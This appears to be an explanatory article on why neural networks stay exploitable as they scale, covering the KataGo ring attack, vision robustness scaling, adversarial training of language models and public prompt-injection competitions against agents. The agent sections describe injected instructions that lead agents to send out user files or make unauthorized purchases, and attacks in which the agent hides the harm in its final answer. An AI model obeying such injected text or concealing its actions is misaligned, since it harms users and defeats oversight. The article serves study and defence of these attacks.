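# Why trained networks stay exploitable as they scale: common and domain-specific causes in Go, vision and language

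## The problem to be explained and the terms it needs

Adversarial robustness is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how well a system performs when someone is trying to make it fail. Research on the robustness of neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most current AI, grew quickly from around 2013. Researchers had noticed that networks which classified photographs well would misclassify a photograph after a change too small for a person to see. They have since found related failures in game-playing programs and language models, including some far more capable than anything that existed in 2013. Researchers have not settled why these failures persist or whether the failures in different fields are closely related.

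One failure comes from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a small network to play against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The small network won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by getting KataGo to lose a large ring of stones, even though human amateurs beat the small network.

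The usual textbook example in vision is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels correctly. Adding a faint pattern of noise leaves the picture looking the same to humans, but makes the classifier label it a gibbon with more than 99% confidence.

In language, the failure is prompt injection. It affects agents, which are language models that can act for a user, for instance by browsing or sending email. For example, a web page that the agent reads might contain an instruction to send the user's files to an outside address. Sometimes the agent sends them, even though the user didn't ask it to.

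*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) groups Go programs, image classifiers and language models as systems that fail catastrophically on adversarial inputs. The language-model work it cites is about getting a model to produce forbidden content, which is related to prompt injection but not quite the same. The grouping is fair as a list of results, but it doesn't explain why any of these systems fail.

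### Average case and worst case

Average-case performance is how well a system does on the inputs or opponents it ordinarily meets. Worst-case performance, or robustness, is how well it does when someone searches for the inputs or moves on which it fails. Write $L(x)$ for the system's error on input $x$, $D$ for the ordinary distribution of inputs, and $A(x)$ for the set of inputs an attacker could turn $x$ into. The two quantities are then

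$$\text{average-case error} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[L(x)], \qquad \text{worst-case error} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} L(x')\Big].$$

The second depends heavily on $A$. A classifier that withstands any tiny change to an image's pixels may still fail when someone rotates the image, so "robust" means little unless we know which attacks are allowed.

KataGo plays extremely well in the average case. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked human player, beat it two games to one. But he had a two-stone head start, and in the deciding game he had five hours to think while KataGo had 20 seconds a move, according to the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞 (2026), in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*.

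An adversarial example, such as the panda, is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a network gets it wrong. An adversarial policy is a player trained solely to beat one particular opponent, using only legal moves. The system under attack is the victim, and a victim is frozen if it does not learn during the attack. Adversarial training means training a network on attacks found against it, in the hope that it will resist those and similar attacks.

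### Exploitability

For game players, worst-case performance has an exact measure. In a two-player zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss. Let a policy $\pi$ be a rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation, and let $v_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be player 1's expected result when the two policies meet. The value of the game is the best result that player 1 can guarantee against every possible opponent:

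$$v_1^* = \max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} v_1(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

The opponent that holds a given $\pi_1$ to its lowest result is the best response to it. Exploitability is how far that lowest result falls short of the value:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_1) = v_1^* - \min_{\pi_2} v_1(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

*Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) also defines exploitability for one player at a time, but from the attacker's side, as the best response's payoff minus what the attacker would get under perfect play. Because the game is zero-sum, the two expressions are equal. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) computes the same shortfall for each player and defines exploitability as the average of the two. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) also uses the average. Because definitions differ, it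 is worth checking which one a paper uses before comparing figures.

Rock-paper-scissors has value 0 when a win scores +1 and a loss scores −1. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who always chooses paper, so that player's exploitability is 1. Choosing at random with equal odds brings exploitability down to 0. As Timbers and colleagues point out, the random player only breaks even against the one who always chooses rock, so being unexploitable is different from being good at exploiting others.

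Nobody can compute exact exploitability in Go, because that would require searching the whole game, which has around $10^{170}$ decision points. The exact value would also be surprisingly uninformative. Under the usual scoring, White gets some points plus a half for moving second, which rules out draws, so perfect play wins for one color or the other. If a program always answers the same position with the same move and has even one losing line when playing the winning color, it is exactly as exploitable as a program that resigns on move one. Timbers and colleagues observe this about chess and suggest looking at how hard an exploit is to learn.

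Researchers on Go now train an adversary and report its win rate as a lower bound on exploitability, along with how much computation its training took. Wang and colleagues used about 14% as much computation as had gone into KataGo. They also wanted their adversary to lose to weak players, since otherwise it might just be a stronger Go program.

### How a Go program chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group, however far it stretches, and takes its stones off the board. A player may also pass. Two passes in a row end the game, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

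With about 250 choices at each of about 150 moves, the full tree of continuations has roughly $10^{360}$ positions, by the estimate of Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*. KataGo copes in the manner of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the professional Lee Sedol in 2016, and of its successor AlphaZero. A neural network takes the board as input and has two main outputs. The policy output is a probability for each possible next move, and the value output is an estimate of the chance of winning. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then looks ahead, growing a tree of continuations one position at a time. Starting from the current board, it walks down the tree, and at each position $x$ where it is the program's turn it takes the move $c$ with the highest

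$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of all the positions examined from $c$ onward, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the policy's probability for $c$, $S$ counts the positions in the tree from a given point down, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms. At the opponent's turns the search subtracts the second term and takes the lowest total. So the search returns to moves that have looked good, and also tries moves that the policy rates as probable but that it has rarely explored. After a set number of visits (positions examined before each move), the program chooses its move, favoring the one with the largest tree under it. Search can correct the network's first estimate, but the network's outputs determine where the search goes and how it scores most of the positions it reaches.

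The program trains by self-play, which means playing against copies of itself. Each round of training adjusts the policy output toward the moves the search arrived at, and the value output toward the actual result of the game. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search produces better games to learn from. AlphaGo first learned by imitating about 30 million moves of strong human players, but AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, used no human games. A program trained this way learns almost entirely from positions that two copies of itself would reach.

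### What each attacker can do

| | Image classifier | Go program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The pixels of a picture | One player's moves | Some of the text the agent reads |
| Main limit | The change must be small | The moves must be legal | Few limits on wording; the text must reach the agent |
| Length of the attack | One input | A whole game, with the victim replying to each move | One text, or several over a task |
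| What counts as failure | A wrong label | A lost game | An action the user did not ask for |

These differences are the first reason to doubt that the failures have one cause. The attacker of an image classifier makes very small changes to an ordinary picture. KataGo's opponent cannot affect KataGo's stones except by capturing them, but has a whole game to steer play into unusual positions. In prompt injection, the attacker can plant a plain English sentence of a kind the model is supposed to obey when the user writes it, so the attack needs neither small changes nor unusual situations.

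Researchers have tried to apply the vision setting to Go, but it fits badly. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lan and colleagues (2022) added two chosen moves to a Go position, much as one might alter a few pixels in an image. KataGo then played poorly if it had fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can force a move on the opponent has easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign. Timbers and colleagues, who trained an adversary against their own copy of AlphaZero, instead likened their exploit to an image of pure noise that a network labels a dog. They contrasted this with a photograph of a dog that the network labels a car, where a recognizable image is mislabeled, as in the panda example.

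Still, all this is only a reason for doubt. The attacker's powers determine which inputs reach the network, but a cause has to explain why the network gets those inputs wrong. Attackers with quite different powers might be exploiting the same weakness.

### Shared symptoms and shared mechanisms

A common cause is one mechanism that produces the failures in several domains. A domain-specific cause depends on one domain's architecture, data or task. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo as their target because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so that a successful attack would suggest that many other systems are vulnerable too. Later in the same paper they allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The exploit supports the broader conclusion if its cause is common, but is mostly evidence about Go if its cause is specific to Go.

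Similar-looking failures do not establish a common cause, as two attacks on KataGo show. Before Wang and colleagues found the ring attack, they trained an adversary that got KataGo to pass too early. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and the automatic scoring gave it the win because the scoring rules for computer Go leave hopeless stones on the board that human players would agree to remove. This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. A new adversary trained against the patched version found the ring attack, which also beats the unpatched version.

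In both attacks, a superhuman program loses to a player that amateurs can beat. But banning the program from passing stops only one of them, so the immediate mechanisms must differ. Some deeper fault, perhaps in self-play, could still lie behind both. This patch also created a new weakness, because in some positions every move loses stones and the right choice is to pass. Another adversary learned to set up such positions, and it beat the patched KataGo but lost to the original. A few lines of code caused that failure, so there is no reason to expect it in an image classifier.

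An intervention that works in several domains would be stronger evidence of a shared mechanism. Adversarial training is somewhat effective for image classifiers and protects KataGo against the particular adversary it has trained on, but this is weak evidence about causes, because training on a failure tends to repair it whatever produced it. An intervention aimed at one suspected mechanism would be more informative. If removing a certain kind of pattern from the training data made classifiers harder to fool, and the equivalent change did the same for a Go program, the shared result would be hard to attribute to coincidence.

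A prediction carried from one domain to another would also count. Something like this has happened within Go, where the ring attack, found on KataGo, works on several other programs. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, states that a property shared by the programs is a more likely explanation than a separate weakness in each. That seems right, but it applies only to Go programs. The ring attack cannot be used on an image classifier, so a prediction between domains has to concern the mechanism. For example, one could measure how the failure rate in vision depends on how often similar inputs appeared in training, then use that relationship to predict which positions a Go program will misjudge.

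There are five main candidate explanations, and more than one may be true. Three could in principle apply to any trained network. The first is that networks rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict the right answer on ordinary data but that a small change to the input can reverse. The second is that training covers only a small part of the situations an adversary could create and leaves the network's behavior in the rest to chance. The third is geometric. It holds that inputs have so many dimensions that many tiny changes can add up, and that networks store more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition and makes the features interfere with one another. The other two explanations are specific to a domain. In Go, the networks' architecture may be badly suited to recognizing a closed ring. Language models may be exploitable because they receive instructions and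 data in a single stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates what they should obey from what they should only read.

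## What scale has improved and what it has not

All five explanations are meant to account for why networks stay exploitable as they grow, but whether networks stay exploitable depends on what grows. Developers can increase model size (the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a network), the amount of ordinary training data, or the amount of computation used for adversarial training. These have had quite different effects, so this section covers them separately.

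The studies of classifiers below report an attack success rate, which is the share of a system's correct answers that become wrong after the attack. The rate excludes inputs the system already got wrong, so that ordinary errors don't count as fragility.

### Image classifiers

The widest comparison in vision covers 36 classifiers whose training sets ran from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested them on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures in 1,000 categories, under six kinds of change. These included shifts in color and brightness, semi-transparent geometric patterns laid over the picture, common image corruptions, and artistic renditions of the same objects. Averaging over the six, they fitted one line for data and another for size, with the success rate in percent:

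$$\text{success rate} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{images}),$$

$$\text{success rate} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

Ten times as much data is associated with an attack success rate about 3 percentage points lower, and ten times as many parameters with a rate about 13 points lower. Because the relationship is logarithmic, each further gain requires a larger increase in scale. Going from one billion images to ten billion lowers the rate no more than going from one million to ten million.

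The two lines partly reflect the same effect, since developers usually train large models on large datasets (the correlation between size and data was 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both at once, the coefficient for size barely changed, to −12.53, but the one for data shrank to −0.46. On that fit, the full range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images accounts for only about 2 points, while the range from the smallest model to the largest accounts for about 27. The exact split is somewhat uncertain, because nobody trains huge models on tiny datasets and the fit has to extrapolate to that case.

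The choice of training images seems to matter more than their number. The best result, a 10.3% success rate, came from DINOv2-G, which learned from 142 million curated images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images nearly matched it. Most of the CLIP models, which learn from images and captions from the web, did worse than expected for the amount of data they were trained on. However, more data almost always helped for a given CLIP architecture.

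These results are good news for larger classifiers, but they are closer to a measure of average-case performance on a strange set of pictures than of worst-case performance. The same fixed recipes produced the changes for every model, and nobody searched for the change that would make a particular network fail on a particular picture. Zimmerli and colleagues leave attacks that use a network's gradients (the directions in which its error rises fastest) to future work.

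In their experiments, six people sorted patterned pictures into ten categories and stayed above 93% accuracy at every strength of pattern. At the greatest strength, even the best models misidentified about 13% of the pictures that people could identify. One of the two models closest to the human scores was a ResNet50, an old design with only about 26 million parameters, retrained for three passes on data in which half the pictures carried such patterns. Without this retraining, the same network did badly even under faint patterns. So a small amount of targeted training helped about as much as a large increase in scale. The protection carried over to patterns of a different shape, size or rotation, but not to patterns in new colors.

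The main scaling result for attackers who search and can see inside the network is from 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues, whose work Zimmerli and colleagues summarize, studied CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, using large amounts of synthetic training images. Accuracy under attack rose with both model size and data, and better synthetic images reduced the compute needed for adversarial training. But the gains leveled off near 90%. Part of the shortfall comes from the test itself, because some altered pictures no longer clearly show what their label says, and people misjudge them too. The set $A(x)$ from the previous section then contains inputs whose right answer has changed, and no classifier could score 100% on them. This ceiling is therefore weak evidence of a permanent flaw in networks, but the slow climb toward it is still a problem for anyone hoping to reach it by scale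 alone.

### Language models without adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran the corresponding experiments on two families of language models, with attacks that do search. The Pythia models range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and differ in little besides size, because they share one design and learned from the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The Qwen2.5 models are newer and more capable, and range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

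Howe and colleagues turned the models into classifiers and fine-tuned them, meaning that they trained them further, on 20,000 examples of each task. There were six tasks with two possible answers:

- whether an email is spam
- whether a film review is positive
- which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful
- which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless
- whether two passwords match
- which of two words is longer

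In a seventh task, safety-trained versions of Qwen2.5 wrote free text and were supposed to refuse harmful requests. The attacker could append a short string of tokens to the input. The correct answer stayed the same, by construction in two tasks and according to manual checks of samples in the others.

Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no visible difference. Within the Qwen2.5 family, size helped somewhat with film reviews and harmlessness, but not with spam. These failures had little to do with accuracy on unaltered text. Even the smallest Pythia model labeled 98% of unaltered emails correctly, which left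 larger models almost no room to improve on them.

An earlier write-up by the same team, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), suggests a reason for the irregularity. The team fine-tuned copies of the same model saved at slightly different points in the last 3% of its original training, and also varied the random starting values. These small changes could affect the success rate more than a doubling of model size did, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. They guess that training can reach many solutions that do about equally well on clean data, that only some of these also do well on attacked data, and that which one a model reaches is largely luck. They could not test this fully because each Pythia model had only one original training run. If they are right, ordinary training does not select for the robust solutions, and there is no reason to expect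 a larger network trained the same way to reach one.

The exception was the free-text task, where each larger Qwen2.5 model resisted attacks better than the next smaller one. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the safety training these models had already received, and their next experiments support that explanation.

### What adversarial training adds

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues ran the attack on 200 examples against the current model, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean inputs usually held steady or improved.

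Adversarial training also took little compute compared with the models' original training. On the spam task, an attacker using 0.0001% of a Pythia model's original training compute succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the original compute, the same attacker succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round takes so much more compute in a larger model that small models reached the same level with less compute overall. A large model is therefore an advantage when attacked examples are scarce, for instance when people have to write them by hand. Larger models that started out more robust kept their lead but did not extend it.

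Protection against one attack carried over unevenly to others. When the attacker put the string near the end of the text instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably protected. The evidence on training against weak attacks is mixed. In the 2024 experiments, training against random strings helped only the larger models resist strings found by search. In the 2025 experiments, which covered a wider range of sizes, smaller models benefited more.

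### Whether defense keeps up with attack

Attackers can buy more compute too. Howe and colleagues found that success rates rise smoothly as the attacker spends more. Their model of the relationship, for an attacker who spends compute $\kappa$ and succeeds with probability $\rho$, is

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each case. While successes are rare, this says that the success rate grows as a power of the attacker's compute.

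They then fixed the success rate at 2% and asked how much compute an attacker needs to reach it as the defender does more adversarial training. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, the results for each model size follow roughly a straight line, which means that

$$C_{\text{attack}} = c\,(C_{\text{defense}})^{s}.$$

The exponent $s$ is the slope of the line. With a slope of 1, the attacker would have to double its compute whenever the defender did. The slope was below 1 in every case that Howe and colleagues studied.

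Suppose, for illustration, that $s = 0.5$ and $a = 1$. If the defender doubles the compute spent on adversarial training, the attacker needs $2^{0.5} \approx 1.41$ times as much compute to keep succeeding 2% of the time. An attacker who also doubles their compute has about 1.41 times what they need, so the odds of success rise by that factor and the success rate goes from 2% to about 2.8%. After ten doublings on both sides, it is roughly 40%. To hold the rate at 2%, the defender would have to quadruple their compute each time the attacker doubles theirs.

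A slope below 1 does not mean that attack takes less compute than defense overall, because the attacker's figure covers only a single input. The attacker has to spend that compute again for each new input, while the defender spends it once to protect every input. The line also shifts with model size, so that a given amount of defensive compute forces the attacker to use more compute against larger models. If that trend continued, sufficiently large models would eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. This extrapolation assumes that the attacker uses the attack the defender trained on. When Howe and colleagues tested the models against a different attack, the slope was worse for the defender. However, their method of generating attacked examples used a lot of compute, and a more efficient one could improve the slope for the defender.

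### Agents under public attack

Agents are harder to score than classifiers because an attacker can make them fail in more ways than an experimenter can list in advance. Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems, has dealt with this by running competitions that pay members of the public to attack agents in simulated settings. It ran two of these with government AI institutes and several of the companies that build the models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the first, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the second.

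| | 2025 competition | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Route of attack | The user's own messages, or material the agent reads | Material the agent reads |
| What counted as success | A breach of the agent's rules | Usually a harmful action plus a final answer that hid it |

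In the 2025 competition, every model failed at least once in every scenario. Attacks through the user's own messages succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and prompt injections succeeded in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorized purchase, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Gray Swan then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, some of which had not taken part. A single attack produced a violation in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks raised the rate to nearly 100% for most models.

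Attack success rates in the later competition were far lower, from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drop does not show a year's progress, because the 2025 figures count sessions, which can contain many attempts, and the later competition usually required attackers to hide the damage as well. Other conditions made attacks easier, since attackers could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Comparisons within each competition are more useful. In the later one, attackers broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 of the scenarios that counted toward the results, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

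Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was only −0.31, with a p-value of 0.3. With only 13 models, the usual 95% interval would run from about −0.7 to +0.3, so capability could matter a good deal or not at all. Comparing individual models is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score around 85% on the science test, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against one and 4.8% against the other. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and clearly more capable, but its robustness had not improved nearly as much.

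Within one company's range, however, attacks succeeded less often against more capable models. The success rates for the Claude 4.5 models were 1.3% for Haiku, 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus, in ascending order of capability. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than raw capability. The Claude results fit what Howe and colleagues saw in much smaller models, where size helped once the models had safety training. But the company may also have put more safety work into its most expensive model, and the competition results can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

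Dziemian and colleagues also replayed successful attacks from each model on all the others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Unrelated weaknesses would not produce this pattern, so the models seem to share a weakness and to differ in how much of it training has covered. However, participants carried ideas from one model to the next, which exaggerates the overlap.

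### The developers' own figures

Developers have started to publish prompt-injection rates in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resisting direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% for resisting indirect attempts, which are hidden in outside material. The gap between direct and indirect attacks seen in the 2025 competition therefore remains.

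Attack success rates in Anthropic's system cards depend heavily on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reported. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%. If each attempt without safeguards had been an independent draw with a 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 79% after eight attempts. The much slower rise means that some cases gave way quickly while others resisted almost every attempt, so an average rate describes neither kind well.

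The coding figures have kept improving. Digital Applied (2026) quotes a 0.41% success rate against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, for attacks that adapt to the model's responses, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. But it also described the model as broadly comparable to its predecessors in resisting attacks on agents, so the fivefold drop in coding does not extend to every setting.

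It is hard to tell from these cards whether scale produced the gains. A new model usually differs from the last one in size, data, safety training and surrounding safeguards, and the published rates don't separate their effects. The developers' own work suggests that targeted training matters. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned through self-play to attack OpenAI's other models, so that the company can fix the weaknesses it finds before wide release. OpenAI built it because human testing was too slow and its newest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. This effort suggests that OpenAI does not expect larger models to become robust by themselves.

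GPT-Red scales up the compute used to find attacks to train on, so targeted training can itself be a form of scaling. The evidence best supports the view that targeted training produces most of the robustness, that larger models learn more from each example of an attack, and that neither model size nor ordinary data reliably replaces targeted training. The low published rates still call for some caution, because a model trained against one attacker may do much worse against another, as Howe and colleagues' small models did when the attack moved to the beginning of the text.

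### What a single cause would have to explain

The trends seem too different to have one cause. Larger image classifiers fail less, across many designs and training methods. Larger language models fail less on some tasks but not on others. How often agents fail depends more on their developer than on their capability. In Go, superhuman strength did not protect KataGo from the ring attack.

Part of the difference between vision and language comes from how robustness was measured. The steady gains in vision were measured on pictures altered in fixed ways, while the uneven results in language came from attacks that searched for a weakness. The vision work of Bartoldson and colleagues is more comparable to the work on adversarially trained language models, since both use searching attackers and train against them. In both, larger models do better, but no size is immune, so this evidence is still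 consistent with a common cause.

Differences within one domain are harder to explain only by the networks' design or the number of dimensions they work with. Under the same kind of attack, the same Pythia networks became much more robust with size at judging film reviews but no more robust at comparing the lengths of words. Either cause ought to affect both tasks in roughly the same way, so the explanation would also need to include something about the tasks, such as which patterns the training data offers for solving them.

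A common cause would also have to explain how far protection spreads. Classifiers trained on patterned pictures handled new shapes but not new colors. Language models trained on strings at the end of a text handled strings slightly earlier if the models were large, but not strings at the start. In both domains, training fixed the failures it covered and some similar ones, but nobody had predicted where the protection would end. An explanation that predicted this limit in pictures, text and Go would be a much stronger candidate for the common cause than one that predicted only that attacks will exist.

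## Architecture as the cause: Go networks and rings of stones

David Wu, who created KataGo, has given the most detailed explanation of its failure. He thinks the kind of network KataGo uses makes it easy to learn a way of counting liberties that goes wrong when stones form a ring. Researchers have since built a strong Go program around a different kind of network to test this hypothesis.

### How the adversary found the ring

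Wang and colleagues trained an adversary by having it play against a frozen KataGo. Its network had KataGo's architecture but started with random parameters. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to that network's parameters. When it searched, it used KataGo's policy output to predict KataGo's replies. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

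A random network loses every game to KataGo at full strength and learns little from losing, so the team first trained the adversary against an early, weaker version of KataGo that did not search. They moved to later versions as the adversary's win rate rose, and then increased KataGo's search in steps up to 131,072 visits.

The adversary came to rely on rings only partway through its training. A Go expert on the team reviewed games from different stages and found no consistent strategy in the earliest ones, where weak versions of KataGo misjudged liberties in many kinds of position. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was getting KataGo to build large groups with few liberties. Most of these groups were not rings, and the strategy almost never worked when KataGo had 4,096 visits. Rings became the main strategy from about 270 million steps. Late in training, the adversary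 also learned to complete the trap more moves before the capture, which makes it harder for KataGo's search to detect in time.

The finished adversary won about 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It also played members of the public on a Go server, where it settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank, over more than 2,300 games.

### A game, step by step

Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail, with KataGo playing Black at 1,600 visits. The adversary opens with poor moves, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90%. That estimate would be reasonable against any normal opponent.

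At move 20, the adversary starts building a small square of four white stones in one quarter of the board. By ordinary standards these stones are dead, meaning White cannot save them if Black plays properly. Elsewhere the adversary plays close to the edge and leaves the center to KataGo, which plays Black. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helps later, because KataGo becomes so strong in the center that it leaves many of White's moves there unanswered.

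From move 74 the adversary starts using the dead stones. Over more than a hundred moves, KataGo's black stones in the top left link up into a ring, while the adversary gradually builds a wall around the outside. KataGo can still save the ring with a simple move that a person who has played for a few months might find, but it plays elsewhere. At move 189 the adversary closes the last way out. The game goes on for another 109 moves, but KataGo has no chance of recovering.

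In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then drops sharply, often one move before the capture. The adversary also gets KataGo to build the ring in games the adversary loses. In each of ten such games, KataGo formed a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them, the adversary had a chance to capture it but played the wrong move.

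### Counting liberties by passing numbers along

KataGo's network is convolutional. Each layer computes the values for a point on the board from the previous layer's values at that point and the eight points around it. Except through some board-wide averages, information travels only one point further per layer. Wu, who set out his hypothesis in comments on the forum LessWrong in 2023, compares this to a game of telephone.

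Liberties matter because they determine how many moves it takes to capture a group. A large group's liberties can be spread over the whole board, so a convolutional network has to add them up by passing numbers from stone to stone. Wu gives the example of a stone that has one liberty of its own, 3 counted so far to its east and 1 to its west. The network adds the stone's own liberty to each count, passing 4 to the west and 2 to the east, and the total at the stone is 5.

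To write this down in general, let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$, and let $N(i)$ be the stones of the same group that touch it. The number passed from stone $i$ to its neighbor $j$ is

$$m_{i\to j} = \ell_i + \sum_{k\in N(i),\,k\neq j} m_{k\to i},$$

and the count at stone $i$ is

$$c_i = \ell_i + \sum_{k\in N(i)} m_{k\to i}.$$

The first sum leaves out $j$, so a number never goes straight back where it came from. If the group has the shape of a tree, with branches but no loops, there is exactly one path between any two stones. Each liberty then reaches each stone once, and the count is right. (An empty point that touches two stones of the group needs a separate correction, which Wu also mentions.)

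In an invented example, four stones stand in a row with 1, 0, 2 and 1 liberties next to them, so the group has 4 liberties. The third stone has 2 of its own and receives 1 from each side, for a total of 4. The first stone has 1 of its own and receives 3 from its right, which also makes 4.

Now take sixteen black stones that form the outline of a five-by-five square, with 3 liberties in total, each touching a single stone. Number the stones around the ring, so that stone 17 is stone 1 again. After $t$ rounds of passing, the count at stone $i$ is

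$$c_i(t) = \ell_i + \sum_{k=1}^{t}\left(\ell_{i-k}+\ell_{i+k}\right).$$

In a row of stones, the sum stops growing because the terms beyond the two ends are zero. A ring has no ends, so the sum keeps growing. After 16 rounds, the numbers have gone all the way around in both directions, and a stone with no liberties of its own has a count of 6 instead of the correct 3. After 32 rounds, its count is 12.

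The difference can decide a game. Suppose the white stones surrounding the ring have 5 liberties. White needs three moves to capture the ring and Black needs five to capture the surrounding stones, so Black is losing the race and must defend at once. If the ring's count is 12 instead of 3, Black seems to be winning comfortably and has no reason to respond. KataGo behaves this way in the real games. A trained network would not hold exact whole numbers like these, but a count that is much too high would have the same effect.

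The correct count is the size of a set. If $E(i)$ is the set of empty points next to stone $i$, then a group $G$ has

$$\Big|\bigcup_{i\in G} E(i)\Big|$$

liberties. The union contains each point once, however many paths lead to it. To compute it by moving from stone to stone, a program must remember which stones and points it has already counted. As Wu points out, programmers make the same mistake when they forget this check, and their code then works on trees and fails on loops.

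A network could pass along some record of where each liberty came from, but that would be harder to learn and use more of its capacity. The benefit would be small, because large rings in real danger occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, by Wu's estimate. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, are very common, and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

The hypothesis is that convolution makes the faulty count easy to learn and that ordinary games provide little training signal to replace it. Wu was over 70% confident in this general account but less sure of the details.

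At most, convolution makes it harder for a network to learn to judge rings correctly. The adversary's network is also convolutional, yet it learned to handle rings well enough to win with them after playing a great many games that contained them. It may still misjudge some rings, which could explain a few of its losses.

### Breaking the ring

Wu opened the ring in many of the positions that KataGo misjudged, leaving everything else unchanged, and the error disappeared. This happened even when the inner stones remained surrounded, as long as the surrounding group no longer linked back to itself. Whether the liberties lay inside or outside the ring made no difference. Wu was replying to a commenter who doubted the hypothesis because KataGo solves other problems with liberties inside a group. He answered that those problems contain no large ring, so his hypothesis predicts that KataGo will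 solve them.

Wang and colleagues made similar but more tightly controlled comparisons, using pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. Only one position in each pair contained a complete ring. The differing stones did not change the best moves or the fate of any group, and they changed the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

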